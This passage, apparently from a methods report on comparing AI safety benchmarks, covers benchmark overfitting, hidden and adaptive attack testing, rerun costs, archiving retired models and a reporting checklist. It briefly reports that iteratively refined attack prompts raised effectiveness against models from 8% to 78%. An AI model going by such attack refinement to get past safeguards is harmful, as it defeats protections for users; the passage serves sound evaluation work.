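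Another objection is that a fixed test encourages developers to train for it. Keeping the prompts hidden helps, but testing a hosted model means sending them to its provider. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways a benchmark can become unreliable. MLCommons can threaten to exclude developers who tune their systems to the test, but outsiders would struggle to prove such tuning.

Even secret prompts can't represent an attacker who adapts. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others. To measure resistance to this kind of attacker, testers can run the same search program on every model, with the same number of tries, and let the prompts vary. Others can repeat this procedure, but the results vary more between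 runs, as they did in Mitra's three runs on Gemma 2. Each model therefore needs several runs.

A comparison could combine a public test set that anyone can rerun, a hidden set that shows whether models have learned the public one, and an adaptive attack. If a family leads on all three, its lead is much less likely to depend on one test's weaknesses.

### Who pays for reruns and keeps retired models?

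Repeating an evaluation as large as the original HELM study for every new model would be hard even for a rich laboratory. The 2022 study tested 30 models on 42 tasks and made about 17.4 million requests. According to systems-analysis.ru, it cost about $38,000 in fees to commercial providers and used about 19,500 hours on graphics processors.

A yearly rerun of a safety comparison could collect five responses to each of 500 shared prompts from eight checkpoints. That would produce 20,000 responses, about 0.1% of the number of requests in the original HELM study. Having people label 200 responses from each checkpoint to measure the judge's errors would take about 27 hours, at a minute per response. Keeping a project staffed for years may be harder than paying for the computing. HELM's maintainers say they no longer have the capacity to support research collaborations.

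The provider is the obvious choice to preserve a retired hosted model, since it already has the weights, the filters and the default system prompt. It could store the files and run the model for only, say, one week a year, when researchers could submit prompts and collect responses. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity to some paying customers suggests that continued access is technically possible, at least for a while.

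Researchers would then have to trust the provider to run the old model unchanged. They could check by resending some prompts from before the retirement and comparing the new responses with the saved ones, using a statistical test like the one by Gao and colleagues. A provider may still object to the cost, or may have retired a model because it was unsafe. Limiting access to approved researchers would address much of the safety concern.

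A public body could hold copies instead, which would protect the archive if the company closed or changed its policy. Government institutes have some relevant experience. In a joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) ran part of AILuminate and other tests in several languages, and people checked the results. But storing a commercial model's weights is a much bigger responsibility. The institute would need strong protection against theft, and it would also need the provider's filters and software to reproduce what users had received.

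Until someone offers such an archive, the most dependable option is to collect a model's responses before its shutdown date and store them with more than one institution. This needs no special access and preserves enough data to rescore the model or link its results to a later edition of the same test.

### What to report

A safety comparison should give these details for every model:

- **Model:** the exact checkpoint and file hashes, or the snapshot and the company that served it.
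- **Configuration:** the full system prompt, chat format, decoding settings, reasoning mode, filters and limit on response length.
- **Software:** the versions of the programs that ran the model and the test.
- **Prompts:** the edition of the test, the number of prompts and the number of responses to each.
- **Judge:** its exact version, instructions and settings, with its error rates for each model.
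- **Dates:** when the model responded and when the judge scored the responses.
- **Scoring rule:** how the testers counted partial refusals, empty replies, technical failures and missing verdicts.
- **Uncertainty:** a margin of error for each difference, preferably from a paired calculation.
- **Raw responses:** where they are and who can get them.

The sentence that states the result should contain the most important of these details. "Llama is safer than Mistral" leaves out all of them. One result from Röttger and colleagues could instead read: "In 2023, at temperature 0 and without a system prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat fully or partly refused all 200 dangerous questions in XSTest, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 refused 72, according to human labels."
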